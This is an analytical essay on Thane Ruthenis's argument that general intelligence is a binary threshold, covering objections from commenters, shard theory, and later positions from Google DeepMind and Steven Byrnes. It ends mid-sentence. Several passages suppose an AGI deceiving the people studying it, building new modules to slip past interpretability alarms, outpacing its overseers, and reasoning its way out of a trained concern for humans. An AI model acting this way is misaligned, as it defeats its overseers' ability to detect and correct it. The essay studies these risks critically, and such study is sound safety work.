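# Thane Ruthenis's "Least Forgiving Take on Alignment" and the Threshold of General Intelligence

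## The post and its argument for a threshold

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers, or humanity at large, want. Researchers disagree widely about how hard this will be once systems become much more capable than people, and some expect that a single failure would kill everyone. Thane Ruthenis's *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues for the pessimistic end of this range. It was published on May 2, 2023 on LessWrong, a site that hosts much of the informal debate on AI risk. Ruthenis is an "agent-foundations researcher", someone who studies the theory of goals, plans and models of the world, and by September 2025 was working on an agenda for worlds "where alignment is punishingly hard and we only get one try".

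A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. They train it by gradient descent, in which a program repeatedly measures the network's error on some text and slightly adjusts each of the network's billions of internal numbers to reduce that error. Developers don't write the resulting software by hand, so they can't simply read it to see how it works. Interpretability researchers try to work out from the internal numbers what a network is computing.

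IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* notes that experts have no consensus on what should qualify as AGI, though most people who use the term have in mind something like human ability across most intellectual work. Ruthenis uses it more narrowly, to mean a system that contains the particular algorithm that makes people generally intelligent, however little the system uses it. Under this definition, an unimpressive system could be an AGI while a very impressive one might not be.

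### The claims and the belief behind them

Ruthenis attributes the "least forgiving" view to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and John Wentworth, and contrasts them with Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models from human feedback, and with the staff of the major AI companies. The view comes to this:

- Humanity gets one attempt. Capabilities jump sharply when a system becomes an AGI, and trial and error fails at that point.
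- The AGI's values have to be exactly right. Rough alignment is not enough, capable minds do not drift towards niceness on their own, and alignment achieved in a weak system probably won't last as the system becomes superintelligent.
- Nobody can dodge the problem by building an AGI without goals or with the dangerous abilities cut out. The ability to engineer nanotechnology and the ability to deceive are at bottom one ability. Ruthenis compares separating them to building an AGI that can drive red cars but not blue ones.
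- AI cannot do the alignment research. A system short of AGI won't produce anything useful, and a system that could would itself need aligning first.
- Weak interpretability tools, along with other ways of supervising or containing AI, won't carry over to AGI.
- Strong interpretability, perhaps built on agent-foundations theory, is promising, but the bar is high.

Ruthenis shares the view but warns that the three researchers "may (and do) disagree" with this way of framing it, or with the importance it gives to one belief. Yudkowsky's own writing supports this warning. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he calls alignment "lethally difficult", but adds that he is not talking about "ideal or perfect goals", which sounds less strict than the demand for exactly right values. The list is therefore safer to read as Ruthenis's position than as a record of the researchers' views.

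Ruthenis ruled out shortcuts and second chances but still thought alignment could be solved in practice. By Ruthenis's account, Yudkowsky and Soares put the chance of doom at perhaps 90% or more, while Wentworth thought survival more likely than not. Ruthenis leaned towards Wentworth's estimate.

Ruthenis derives the whole list from the belief that "the general-intelligence property is binary", meaning that a system either has it or lacks it. On this view, a system past the threshold is far more capable and also works differently inside, so the safeguards and tools that people built for earlier systems fail just when failure is fatal. A system below the threshold is too limited for real intellectual progress, so it can't do the research that would make the crossing safe. The argument depends equally on this second claim, because if there were a long stretch in which AI systems were good enough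 to help with alignment but still too weak to take over, researchers could iterate and hand much of the work to the AI. For the argument to hold, that stretch must not exist, or must be so short and so hard to recognise that nobody makes use of it.

### Why generality might be all-or-nothing

Human thought looks like a mess of different abilities, and Ruthenis grants that it seems odd to expect a single principle underneath. Ruthenis offers two analogies to make the idea seem less odd.

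The first is Turing-completeness. A system for manipulating data is Turing-complete if, given enough memory and time, it can carry out any computation that a computer can. A machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory can check whether the brackets in a line of text match only if they nest no deeper than some limit, and rearranging the states will never remove the limit. If the machine is given an unlimited tape to write on and read back, then with the right instructions it can match brackets to any depth, sort lists, play chess and simulate every other computer. It does not pass through a stage at which it can do half of all computations. Ruthenis concludes from this that at least one important capability is binary, and that a system "just short" of it is different in kind.

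Probability theory supplies the second analogy. Suppose that a reasoner gives every statement a number for how plausible it is, and that the numbers must fit common sense in simple cases and must not depend on the order in which the reasoner considers the evidence. E. T. Jaynes, the physicist whose textbook Ruthenis cites, argues that the numbers then have to follow the ordinary rules of probability, up to a change of scale:

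P(A) + P(not A) = 1

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Someone whose beliefs break the rules of probability can end up accepting bets that are certain to lose money. If they put 60% on rain and 60% on no rain, they should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for another worth a dollar if it doesn't. They would then have spent $1.20 to get back exactly $1. Ruthenis uses this case to argue that there may be only one right way to have some abilities, so that every mind with such an ability has the same structure inside.

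Ruthenis then argues that people are already universal, in the sense that they can imagine and model any mathematical object. They can also bundle many objects into one and think about the bundle, as when a chess player sees a series of moves as a strategy or an economist sees many traders as a market. The bundles follow their own rules, so knowing grammar does not tell anyone how a plot works, but people can learn both. If everything in the universe can be described mathematically, then people can in principle understand anything in it. Some systems are too large for a person to hold in mind, but Ruthenis considers this a quantitative limit, which pen and paper can extend.

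In a public quarrel in December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner then leaving Meta, disputed this picture of people and called human generality "simply an illusion". The Decoder reported the exchange in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. His example was chess, which people play badly because they lack the memory to search through the tree of possible moves. Ruthenis's distinction accounts for this example because it sets aside shortages of memory. But a defender could attribute almost any failure of human understanding to memory or speed, which makes it hard to say what a real gap would look like.

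Ruthenis's other claim is that any generally capable agent needs the same ability that people have. An agent is part of the world it acts in, so the world is always too big to fit inside its mind, and it must use simplified models. Such models can work because, for example, one can predict a ball's path without tracking its particles. But the agent can't know beforehand what kinds of objects it will meet at the next level of description, whether in chemistry or in geopolitics, and each level has its own rules. So it must be able to model anything. Ruthenis concludes that an agent without this ability can't build efficient world-models (internal representations of how the environment works) and "can't function as an embedded agent".

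That conclusion is too strong. A cat is much smaller than its world and functions well in it without being able to model arbitrary objects. The argument works for an agent that has to cope with every environment it could meet, but for such an agent the result is close to true by definition. It doesn't show that an AI system must be universal to do valuable work in many environments, including some new ones. Even where universality is necessary, Ruthenis needs the probability analogy to get from "must be able to model anything" to "must do it the way people do", and there is no counterpart here to Jaynes's derivation.

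Ruthenis describes general intelligence as skill at navigating any environment, as a generator of heuristics (rules that recommend actions in particular situations), and as a way of retrieving whatever in the world-model is relevant to the task at hand. Each description assumes a goal, because a heuristic has to be useful for something and a search through one's knowledge has to be a search for something. Ruthenis therefore compares general intelligence to a function in a computer program that takes an objective as one of its inputs and can't do anything meaningful without it.

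The objective can change. A person can work on a chess problem and then plan dinner, using the same general reasoning for both. So the argument, if it works, shows that each step of reasoning has a purpose, but not that the mind doing the reasoning has a lasting one. Whether such a mind ends up with stable goals of its own is a separate question, on which Ruthenis disagrees with proponents of shard theory. They think of an agent's values as many learned influences, each active in its own contexts.

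### A planner that can use any concept

The post leaves it somewhat unclear where in a mind the threshold is supposed to be. When commenters pressed the point, Ruthenis gave a sharper definition. A universally capable system needs a way to construct arbitrary mathematical objects to describe new environments, which Ruthenis identifies with Turing-completeness. It also needs an algorithm that can plan with any such object, and this planning algorithm is general intelligence proper.

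Both are necessary because a system that could only form concepts wouldn't know how to act on them. When it encountered something new, it could add an accurate description to its world-model, but its rules for acting would have been learned for other things. It could acquire new rules only by trial and error or further training. Ruthenis's example is an animal that finds an unfamiliar fruit and tastes it, learning what the fruit is and whether to eat it at the same moment. A planner that keeps up with changes to the world-model would let the system use a concept as soon as it had formed it.

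Ruthenis uses tic-tac-toe as an illustration. Suppose you lose all memory of the game. Someone explains the rules and tells you that in an hour you will play a few rounds against a machine that moves at random. You can spend the hour thinking, and Ruthenis expects you to win easily. You might play practice games in your head, but you wouldn't begin even those with random moves. You would first look at the rules and see, for instance, that the centre is a good square to take, because it lies on four of the eight winning lines, while each corner lies on three and each remaining square on two. You can work this out from the structure of the game, without having to lose one first. For Ruthenis, general intelligence is whatever does this working out.

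The tic-tac-toe example illustrates the ability well but the mechanism less well. The player has forgotten tic-tac-toe but still remembers other games, and knows from them about taking turns, blocking an opponent and holding positions that keep options open. The player may work out a strategy from the rules alone or may adapt an old one. Ruthenis raises this doubt about language models. If a model plays a newly invented game well, the game may be similar to games in its training data, and the model may be blending strategies it already has. The same doubt applies to a person, so playing well doesn't show which method the player used.

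### Language models as a tree of modules

In 2023, Ruthenis had "strong theoretical reasons" to believe that language models were not generally intelligent, but admitted to taking a nervous second look at some of their outputs. If the models lacked the planner, their strong performance needed another explanation.

The explanation begins with a model that is given vulpnftj = -1 and asked to complete 3 + vulpnftj =. The model answers 2. The string "vulpnftj" almost certainly never served as a variable in the training data, so the model has learned something new from the prompt. Ruthenis suggests that this learning is unremarkable, because the network may already have machinery for arithmetic with a list of variables, each with a slot for a name and a slot for a value. The model would recognise the situation and fill the slots with "vulpnftj" and "-1", learning a new fact in a form that was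 set in advance.

Ruthenis claims that language models do everything by using trees of modules with blanks to fill in. In the tree for mathematics, a module near the bottom learns a variable's name. The module above it solves an arithmetic equation, and the one above that solves equations in general, with blanks that determine the kind of equation. A still higher module handles mathematical reasoning as a whole. Other trees cover physics, philosophy and literary analysis, and a prompt can call on several at once. To ponder the meaning of life as Genghis Khan, a model would combine what it has stored about him with what it has stored about thirteenth-century thought, and then put the result into words. There are so many possible combinations that nearly any prompt matches one.

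Psychologists distinguish crystallized intelligence, the use of stored knowledge and skills, from fluid intelligence, the ability to work out how to handle something new. On the module account, language models have a great deal of crystallized intelligence and "zero fluid intelligence". They can fill in the blanks of the modules that gradient descent made during training, but they can't make new ones, so they get no more after training stops. Ruthenis thought the models' output fit this account, because their ideas seemed "stale", variations on what people had already produced.

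The account is a conjecture. Ruthenis assumes that the models have no general intelligence and asks how they could work without it. This is a fair way to show that good answers don't prove generality, but it isn't evidence that the modules exist. The same prompt is equally consistent with the model having learned a general procedure for giving meaning to new symbols and reasoning with them, which would be an early piece of fluid intelligence.

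Ruthenis also makes a concession that weakens the binary view more than the post acknowledges. A model that can write in a hundred programming languages may be able to write in any of them, and one that has mastered a hundred board games may manage the next. "In the limit", Ruthenis writes, this goes "all the way to full general intelligence", because the tree may need only a finite height to cover every kind of problem there is. The objection to this route is that it may be "ruinously inefficient", but inefficiency comes in degrees. If enough crystallized skill adds up to generality, a system can approach generality bit by bit, and the gap between having it and lacking it becomes partly a matter of efficiency.

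### Do the analogies put a threshold ahead?

Ruthenis calls the two analogies "existence proofs", and they do show that a threshold for intelligence is possible, since some capabilities are binary and some may have only one correct form. Showing that current AI has yet to cross such a threshold takes further argument, and Turing-completeness gives that claim little support because it is so easy to achieve. Ruthenis notes that both analogies set low bars. Rule 110 is a row of black and white cells in which each cell changes colour according to its own colour and its two neighbours', and it is Turing-complete. If general intelligence is as easy to achieve, machines may have had it for decades, with the progress since then coming from more memory, more data and better programs. A commenter raised this possibility with Ruthenis, and the two-part definition came out of the exchange that followed.

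The definition avoids the difficulty by moving the threshold into the planner, but the analogy with Turing-completeness doesn't support a threshold there. Ruthenis says that general intelligence is binary because Turing-completeness, its prerequisite, is binary. This doesn't follow. Being alive is a binary prerequisite for playing the violin, yet people play the violin with every degree of skill. The ability to use *any* concept is binary in a trivial sense, since a planner that could use only nine in ten new concepts would not qualify. But Ruthenis's argument requires that such a planner be drastically worse, and the theory of computation doesn't show this.

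Even in computing, a system can fall just short of universality and lose very little usefulness. Some programming languages guarantee that every program finishes, which rules out Turing-completeness, yet programmers have written most of CompCert, a working compiler for the language C, in one of them. Rule 110, a cellular automaton, is universal but impractical to program in. The point at which a system becomes universal is therefore a poor guide to where its usefulness will jump.

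In his reply to LeCun, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described both human brains and current AI models as "approximate Turing Machines", able in theory to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, The Decoder reported. The following month, at Davos, he said that the AI systems of the day were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026). The two statements are consistent, because models can be universal in principle while most of the work toward AGI remains. Universality also doesn't determine whether that work consists of one missing component or many small improvements.

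Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin and Leon Bergen of the University of California San Diego and David Danks of the University of Virginia argue that generally intelligent AI already exists by reasonable standards, and that any exact threshold is "inevitably arbitrary". The philosophy site Daily Nous discussed their essay in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Their view conflicts with Ruthenis's less than it seems to, because they are asking when a system deserves to be called generally intelligent, while Ruthenis is making a claim about what is inside it. The cutoff for using the term could be arbitrary even if the planner is either present or absent in any given system. But someone would have to find the planner to show this, and Ruthenis acknowledged in 2023 that nobody had interpretability tools capable of checking a model for it directly.

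## Objections to the threshold, and Ruthenis's answers

In the comments on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis argued at length with the post's critics. The most persistent, cfoster0, said there is "no such binary intelligence property left for us to unlock". Others accepted some kind of threshold but doubted that abilities would jump when a system crossed it, or that the jump would carry AI past human level before anyone could learn from the result.

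### Is the threshold already behind us?

cfoster0 suggested that machines might have crossed the threshold long ago, perhaps with the neural networks of 1995. Ruthenis thought that if they had, people would have found the algorithm for general intelligence by hand. The symbolic AI of the last century, which relied on hand-written rules, would have succeeded, and programmers would be using the same general method in calculators, sorting routines and image recognition.

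In cfoster0's view, it did succeed, producing planning algorithms, proof assistants and other useful software that people no longer think of as AI. Different tasks turned out to need different algorithms. A low threshold also doesn't make the abilities beyond it easy to reach, because although any computer can in principle run any program, someone still has to find the program.

To find out where Ruthenis placed the threshold, cfoster0 separated three things that might change abruptly:

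- **Architecture.** This is the system's basic design. Turing-completeness is a real threshold here, but computers crossed it decades ago, and many animals probably have similarly general brains.
- **Algorithm.** This is the procedure for learning and planning that runs on the architecture. Several general-purpose procedures exist, gradient descent among them. None is efficient at everything, and cfoster0 saw no sign that people run a special one that other animals lack.
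- **Content.** These are the concepts, facts and skills that the procedure accumulates. People have vastly more of them because language and culture let each generation build on the last. But content accumulates bit by bit, and AI developers already supervise this kind of change.

Ruthenis chose architecture, but then gave the two-part definition, which puts the threshold in the planner. In cfoster0's terms, a planner is an algorithm, and the dispute was about whether algorithms have such a threshold.

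The reply was AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every program that could be producing what it has observed so far. It gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^(−L), so shorter, simpler explanations count for more. Then it picks the action with the highest expected reward across all the programs. AIXI can represent any computable environment and plan with any such representation, so it seems to satisfy both parts of the definition. No computer can run it, but people have built cut-down versions, and cfoster0 pointed out that these have improved results much less than other changes to AI systems have. Generality in planning therefore doesn't look like what AI systems are missing.

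Ruthenis answered that general intelligence is an algorithm for systematically finding those "other changes". cfoster0 found this too abstract to explain much, and compared it to the scientific method, which is also a general recipe for finding improvements but contributes less to them than the instruments, concepts and results that people accumulate while following it.

cfoster0 has the better argument about AIXI. Ruthenis had used the same kind of example against language models, quoting a passage that dismisses AIXI-like algorithms because some would need computers bigger than the universe. If AIXI doesn't count because it needs too much computation, then planning with new concepts must be efficient to count, and the definition doesn't include efficiency. Planning efficiently might still depend on a single trick that people have and current AI lacks, but Ruthenis didn't identify one.

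Another commenter argued that gradient descent on a large network fits Ruthenis's description, since it too can learn almost anything. Ruthenis replies, more convincingly here, that gradient descent needs a measure of error, and when the environment changes, someone who already understands the new environment has to supply a new measure. A general intelligence would have to adapt without that help. This requirement gives the threshold a clearer meaning than Turing-completeness does, although the outside help a system needs could range from a great deal to almost none.

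### What animals and language can show

Ruthenis expected a world without the threshold to be far more baffling than ours. People would watch octopuses carry out sequences of actions that reliably worked, and would be unable even in principle to understand why. Since people seem able to work out what any animal is doing, Ruthenis inferred that human understanding is fully general.

According to cfoster0, this understanding came from time and effort. Early humans understood animals and the wider universe no better than other species did, and they learned more as they pooled their observations and built instruments. The octopus test is also hard to apply, because behaviour beyond human understanding would look the same as behaviour nobody has explained yet. Biologists still disagree about how migrating birds sense the Earth's magnetic field, but they don't conclude that the answer is beyond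 them.

When cfoster0 suggested that many animals might run the general-intelligence algorithm with poorer concepts to work on, Ruthenis replied, "Eh, I can grant that", because a weak general intelligence is hard to tell from a rich set of instincts. This concession weakens the argument, because if apes may already have the algorithm, the gulf between apes and people is no evidence of what happens when a mind acquires it.

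Elsewhere in the exchange, Ruthenis argued more firmly that language and culture can't exist without the planner. Ruthenis reasoned that new concepts are little use without the planner, and that the planner would do no better than trial and error without new concepts, so "animals lack language" and "animals lack language and the planner" amount to the same explanation. cfoster0 objected that the first explanation is simpler, and that language models appear to have language without any universal planner. Ruthenis answered that the models only appear to communicate and that "it's all just reflexes".

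That answer makes the claim very hard to test, since Ruthenis can say that any system using language without the planner isn't really using language. Another participant in the thread gave a better defence. If ordinary animal learning were enough for sophisticated culture, they would expect many more species to have it. Something must have started sophisticated culture in humans, but it could have been a modest improvement, in imitation for instance, that happened to come at the right time, after which culture and genes drove each other's evolution.

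Another commenter, citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, said that people slowly built up their capacity for abstract thought through language, then writing, then ideas such as the Turing machine. This makes a cutoff hard to place, because one high enough to exclude apes and language models may also exclude many people, while one low enough to include all people would also include most animals. Ruthenis referred this commenter to the exchange with cfoster0, which had stalled when Ruthenis suggested that only mathematical frameworks and experiments could take it further. None of this rules out a universal planner, but the differences between people and animals can be explained without one.

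### A threshold without a jump

Another critic agreed that universality is binary but rejected the conclusion. The properties that make a system universal, such as how complex and general its learned heuristics are, probably improve continuously, so a system could become universal without any dramatic change at that moment. This critic thought that the language models of 2023 might already be universal, and that the problems of alignment look much the same on both sides of the threshold, so people can start solving them before AI crosses it.

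Ruthenis replied that universality makes a system self-sustaining. Past the threshold, it can use each concept it forms to build the next without outside help, until working with its own chains of concepts becomes its main way of thinking.

The critic accepted that this would be a new feedback loop, but pointed out that others already exist. For example, AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them more. The critic asked why the new loop should be so much stronger, and added that a new loop would change how fast abilities grow, not how high they are when it starts.

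The effect of the new loop depends on its strength. Suppose existing loops double some measure of ability every year. If the new loop adds a tenth to the growth rate, the doubling time falls to about eleven months, and hardly anyone would notice. If it adds ten times the existing rate, the doubling time falls to about 33 days. Ability doesn't jump in either case, but the second would leave little time to correct mistakes.

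Ruthenis argues for a strong loop on the grounds that existing scientific data may contain enough information to work out new laws of physics, kinds of engineering and techniques of manipulation. A superintelligence could then find them by thinking, which is faster than running experiments. As evidence, Ruthenis points to AI systems that predict how proteins fold better than any method people had designed by hand.

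The protein example shows that people can overlook a lot in data they already have. But DeepMind's AlphaFold, the best-known of these systems, learned from tens of thousands of structures that biologists had worked out by experiment. It learned through ordinary training, with no planner that builds on its own concepts, so it is an example of the loops that already exist. How far pure thought can replace experiments probably also varies by field, and it is likely to go much further in mathematics than in medicine.

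A different commenter found it odd to give GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, a zero for general intelligence, and proposed a geometric series as a better analogy than a switch. Suppose that an initial burst of progress of size a leads to a further burst r times as large, that one to another r times as large again, and so on. If r is below 1, the total is

a + ar + ar² + ar³ + ... = a/(1 − r)

The sum is 2a when r is 0.5, 5a when r is 0.8, and 10a when r is 0.9. At r = 1 it grows without limit. A steady rise in r therefore produces increasingly large gains, then runaway growth, without any new component.

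Nobody has measured anything corresponding to r, so this is only a picture of how things might go. It does separate two claims that Ruthenis joins, because a runaway could happen even if the system worked the same way just below r = 1 as just above it. The runaway would be dangerous, but what people had learned about the system at r = 0.9 might still be useful at r = 1.1.

### Weak AGI and agency overhang

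Ruthenis believes that nearly all people have general intelligence and that nearly all of them are unable to take over the world. A commenter asked why an AGI would be different. Ruthenis answered that brain size limits people's reasoning, that people can't freely rewrite their instincts, and that there is no reason for AI to stall at the same limits. The commenter hadn't suggested that AI would stall there, only that the sudden part of its rise might end at or below human level and give way to ordinary progress. People would then have a true AGI that was too weak to defeat them, and they could make mistakes with it and learn.

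Ruthenis had allowed for this possibility in the post. Modern humans spent thousands of years hunting and gathering before they built civilizations, and an AI might also need time to make full use of its intelligence. The new general-intelligence component, which does the universal planning, might have little computing power. The rest of the system might rarely use it, override it with learned heuristics, or direct it poorly. The result would be a *weak AGI*, a system past the threshold whose general-intelligence component still controls little of what it does. Ruthenis guessed that the component would be powerful from the start, but argued that even a weak one would give researchers little useful practice.

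A weak AGI mostly behaves like a system without the planner, whose contribution is "a rounding error". Suppose heuristics settle 99 of every 100 decisions. A safety method that shapes the heuristics and ignores the planner will seem to work very well, while focusing on the planner will seem like a waste of effort. Researchers will keep the first method, and it will fail once the planner takes over. Ruthenis expects the AI to be significantly smarter than people by then. Even an AI only slightly above human level could keep the initiative, because nobody would have prepared tools to deal with it.

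A weak AGI is also hard to recognise from outside. Ruthenis saw a wide grey area between a system that produces gibberish, which is not an AGI, and one that has outwitted its keepers and taken over the world, which certainly is, and placed the language models of 2023 in that area. Researchers might mistake a weak AGI for another chatbot.

Developers may not even have time to look, because a general-intelligence component could go from nothing to strongly superhuman within a few steps of a single training run. In 2023, language models were extremely capable, even though developers had barely begun to train them to pursue goals on their own. Ruthenis reasoned that if the models were this capable without general intelligence, their "instincts" must be far more advanced than any animal's, and they must have much more computing power than the component needs. Once someone found a way to reward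 general reasoning even slightly, the component could use all these resources. Ruthenis calls this situation an *agency overhang*.

Developers could try to catch the AGI while it is forming by building a detector for the general-intelligence component, running it throughout training and stopping as soon as it goes off. Ruthenis thought this could be part of a workable plan, but the detector doesn't exist, frequent checks would make training slower and more expensive, and the AI might already be dangerous by the time developers stopped.

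The commenter who had asked about human-level AGI then questioned how a weak component would gain power. The models of the time couldn't obtain more computing power or retrain their own networks. Ruthenis meant that continued training would give the component more control over the rest of the model. The commenter couldn't see how, unless the model learned to use its own written output as a program to steer what it did next, which seemed "super exotic". Ruthenis agreed that an AGI would probably need some way of reprogramming itself while running, and doubted that existing designs had one. Models that reason in writing before answering now do something similar, though this doesn't change their networks.

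A commenter suggested that developers could give AI more resources very slowly. Ruthenis called this "workable at the core", but thought that an AGI with the abilities of a human genius could already cause extinction, and that even a mildly superhuman one would be very good at deceiving the people studying it. The commenter doubted that mildly superhuman systems could defeat everyone, since there might not be enough computing power to run them in vast numbers. The commenter also suggested avoiding designs that let a system reprogram itself, and making the world harder to attack so that people could study such systems more safely. Ruthenis agreed that both were worth pursuing.

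Ruthenis's answer still leaves a gap. The component should pass through a stage at which it controls a third or a half, on the way from almost nothing to almost everything. Safety methods that ignored it would then fail often enough for people to notice, and if the system was no smarter than a person, they would probably survive the failures. Agency overhang would rule out such a stage by compressing the whole transition into a few steps of training, but the difficulty of recognising a weak AGI would not. The "one attempt" claim therefore depends mostly on overhang. If developers train models to act as agents and abilities climb steadily, then either the training failed to produce the component or there was no overhang.

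One commenter thought AGI would more likely than not come from systems like AutoGPT, a program then about a month old that lets a language model set itself tasks and use outside tools. The commenter expected such systems to become general gradually, by searching the web, experimenting and storing what they learned. People would then get several attempts at alignment, because the transition would be slow and the agents would do much of their thinking in readable language. Even so, the commenter put the chance of doom at around 50%.

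When someone proposed adding memory to language models, Ruthenis answered that new instincts matter more than stored facts, and that current training probably shapes the models in the wrong way, one that easy fixes can't correct. Ruthenis called this the weakest of the claims and was only about 70% confident in it.

### Does the argument rest on anything?

Another critic had a more basic complaint, that the post "isn't based on anything". It cites blog posts that cite other blog posts, and the critic compared the result to a Jenga tower, which falls if someone moves the wrong block. If an argument needs ten independent claims and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that the whole argument holds is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

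Ruthenis replied that the evidence comes from human psychology, such as research on fluid intelligence and on how people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and planned to collect the papers. Ruthenis added that many parts of the model are only "one storey tall". A third participant defended the post and asked the critic to name the assumptions that looked fragile.

The Jenga calculation is too harsh if some of the claims support one another or aren't needed for the argument. But the research Ruthenis mentioned doesn't help with the disputed step. It shows that people differ in how well they reason about new things, and a trait that comes in degrees is weak evidence for a property that a mind either has or lacks.

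### Two positions from 2025

The same disagreement appears in later work on AI safety. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability will make no large, sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research effort that go into AI. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time, because AI may speed up the research. The assumption lets the researchers plan to test safety methods on each generation of systems and correct the faults before the next. Agency overhang would violate this assumption, because a small change in training would produce an enormous change in ability.

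Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about how to make AGI safe, expects something much closer to what Ruthenis fears. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argues that language models won't lead to superintelligence and that AGI will come from a yet-to-be-invented algorithm that learns more like the human brain does. He thinks that once this algorithm begins to look impressive, getting from there to superintelligence will take very little further research.

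Ruthenis also expected a breakthrough, about as big as the invention of the transformer (the network design behind modern language models), and in 2023 thought AGI was less than ten years away. But Ruthenis expected gradient descent to assemble the planner inside a network, whereas Byrnes thinks the learning algorithm itself is missing. Byrnes's view therefore doesn't require general intelligence to be binary. A new algorithm could overtake the old ones very quickly just by being much better, and years of steady progress in language models would be little help in predicting when.

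## Whether alignment survives the threshold, and the dispute with shard theory

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis expects a system that crosses the threshold to keep its abilities but probably lose its alignment. An AGI's abilities would come from a planner that can pursue any objective using any concept. Its good behaviour would come from heuristics that developers trained and inspected earlier, and each heuristic responds only to the kinds of situation that shaped it.

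Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* gives another reason to expect abilities to carry over further than alignment. When a system has a false belief about the world, its predictions fail and it can learn from the failure. Nothing similar corrects a wrong goal, because the goal can match the developers' wishes in every test and depart from them elsewhere without making any prediction fail.

### What stops working

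Suppose an interpretability tool finds the module a model uses to deceive people and sounds an alarm whenever that module is active. Ruthenis calls such a tool "weak" because it relies on the set of modules staying fixed. An AGI could build a new module that does the same job in a roundabout way without triggering the alarm. If developers deleted the original module, the AGI could build a replacement. Developers could prevent this only by removing the AGI's ability to build modules, but then it would no longer be generally intelligent.

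Ruthenis makes the same argument against scalable oversight, in which AI models help people supervise stronger ones. The overseers would have to be below the threshold, because those are the systems people roughly know how to align. But such systems couldn't keep up with a mind that continually invents new ways to think, and any system that could keep up would itself be an AGI.

Ruthenis's argument assumes that an overseer must follow the stronger system's thinking, but sometimes this isn't necessary. A simple program can verify a proof it could never have found. Plans that affect the world are harder to check, because no fixed rules determine whether a new factory or a new law will do harm. The argument is therefore much stronger for open-ended plans than for work whose correctness people can define in advance.

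The "sharp left turn" is Nate Soares's name for the moment when an AI's abilities suddenly generalise but its alignment doesn't. Ruthenis describes it as the most extreme case of *grokking*, a pattern seen in small neural networks. A network learning a kind of arithmetic may first memorise its training examples and fail on all others. Much later, it quite abruptly starts getting the others right. Ruthenis expects the planner to form in the same way, developing gradually inside the network but appearing suddenly to outside observers.

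Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a small network that had grokked addition modulo 113. They found that the general method had been forming steadily before the test scores jumped. This supports Ruthenis's point that test scores can hide a build-up. It also shows that people can detect the build-up by examining a network's internals, though this network was tiny and had one narrow skill, and the researchers worked out its method first.

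### Useless or dangerous

Ruthenis argues that people can't avoid the difficulty of controlling an AGI by building something less capable, because nothing less would be worth having. Even a system that only does mathematics would have to invent new fields. Different fields study objects that behave very differently, so inventing one means forming new concepts and planning with them. A system that can do this also has the machinery to invent deception, and without that ability it is "not much use". Engineering is worse, because the system must also know a lot about the real world. The same reasoning rules out AI that does alignment research for people.

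Some researchers hoped to use language models as *simulators*, which would imitate agents, including alignment researchers, but have no goals of their own, much as the laws of physics have none. Ruthenis replies that a language model is a collection of heuristics, not a literal simulation of the world, which would take far too much computing power. If training pushed the model past the threshold, those heuristics would be steering a planner, and the model's goals would be only loosely related to predicting text.

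The dilemma conflates having the machinery for deception with being likely to deceive. A mathematician with no knowledge of people and no stake in what they do could have a fully general mind and still be a poor schemer. Ruthenis partly grants this by saying that engineering requires knowledge of reality as well as the basic machinery. The dilemma also defines "useful" too narrowly. Inventing a field is the most demanding kind of research, and much other research consists of running experiments, finding errors and extending known methods. To show that a general planner is likely to deceive, Ruthenis also needs to claim that it ends up with goals of its own and that people can't reliably choose those goals through training.

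### Shard theory's grounds for optimism

Shard theory gives a different account of where goals come from. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed it in 2022, when Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) describes a person's values as made up of "shards", which are influences on choices that form through reward and apply in particular contexts. When someone sees a friend smile, for example, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to that moment, such as the decision to visit or the idea of telling a joke. After many such events, the person has a "friendship" shard that affects their choices whenever friends come to mind.

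Pope and Turner think training may give AI systems values in much the same way. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Pope, says the theory focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. Large networks might contain shards complex enough to model as negotiating with one another. *Shard Theory*, a topic page on LessWrong's sister sites, suggests that such negotiation could explain why people act against their better judgment.

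The theory is a reason for optimism because a shard doesn't have to be perfect. In Turner's example, a person's value for candy might consist of thousands of small rules, such as reaching for candy when it is in view or planning to get some when hungry. If the person loses the rule that makes them salivate at the word "candy", they still value candy. Likewise, two students may both care about school even if one cares slightly more about grades and the other slightly more about learning.

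Turner contrasts two ways a mother might get her son to work hard. She could make him want to do whatever she would judge to be hard work, or make him care about working hard. In the first case, the best plan he can think of may be to fool her, so her judgment must hold up against every trick he can imagine. In the second, fooling her gets him nothing he wants, and he has a reason to avoid situations that would weaken his resolve. If developers can give an AI a strong shard for human welfare in this second way, the AI will help protect that shard.

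In 2023, Ruthenis replied that shards and goals are different kinds of thing. A "protect humans" shard would resist certain kinds of harm in certain mental contexts. Once the AGI found new ways to think about the world, some harmful plans wouldn't trigger the shard, and the planner could then remove it without resistance. Ruthenis compares this to a person who uses exposure therapy to get rid of a phobia, or a kind person who comes to endorse murder through detached utilitarian reasoning. Even very strong shards might not survive, because the outcome of reflection depends on the whole collection of desires.

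The phobia example also fits shard theory. People go to therapy because the phobia stops them from doing things they care about, so one value is overriding another. To show that a planner would discard a strong concern for people, Ruthenis needs to explain what purpose the planner's reflection would serve.

### How many goals might become one

Ruthenis had already given that account in *Value Formation*, a longer post from November 2022, and most of the case for coherent goals is there. It follows an agent from its first crude heuristics to superintelligence. Some process, such as gradient descent or evolution, improves the agent in small steps, and accepts a step only if it helps straight away. At first, the agent has a world-model and many heuristics. Training then adds *general-purpose search*, which is an early version of the planner in the 2023 argument. The two can be written as functions:

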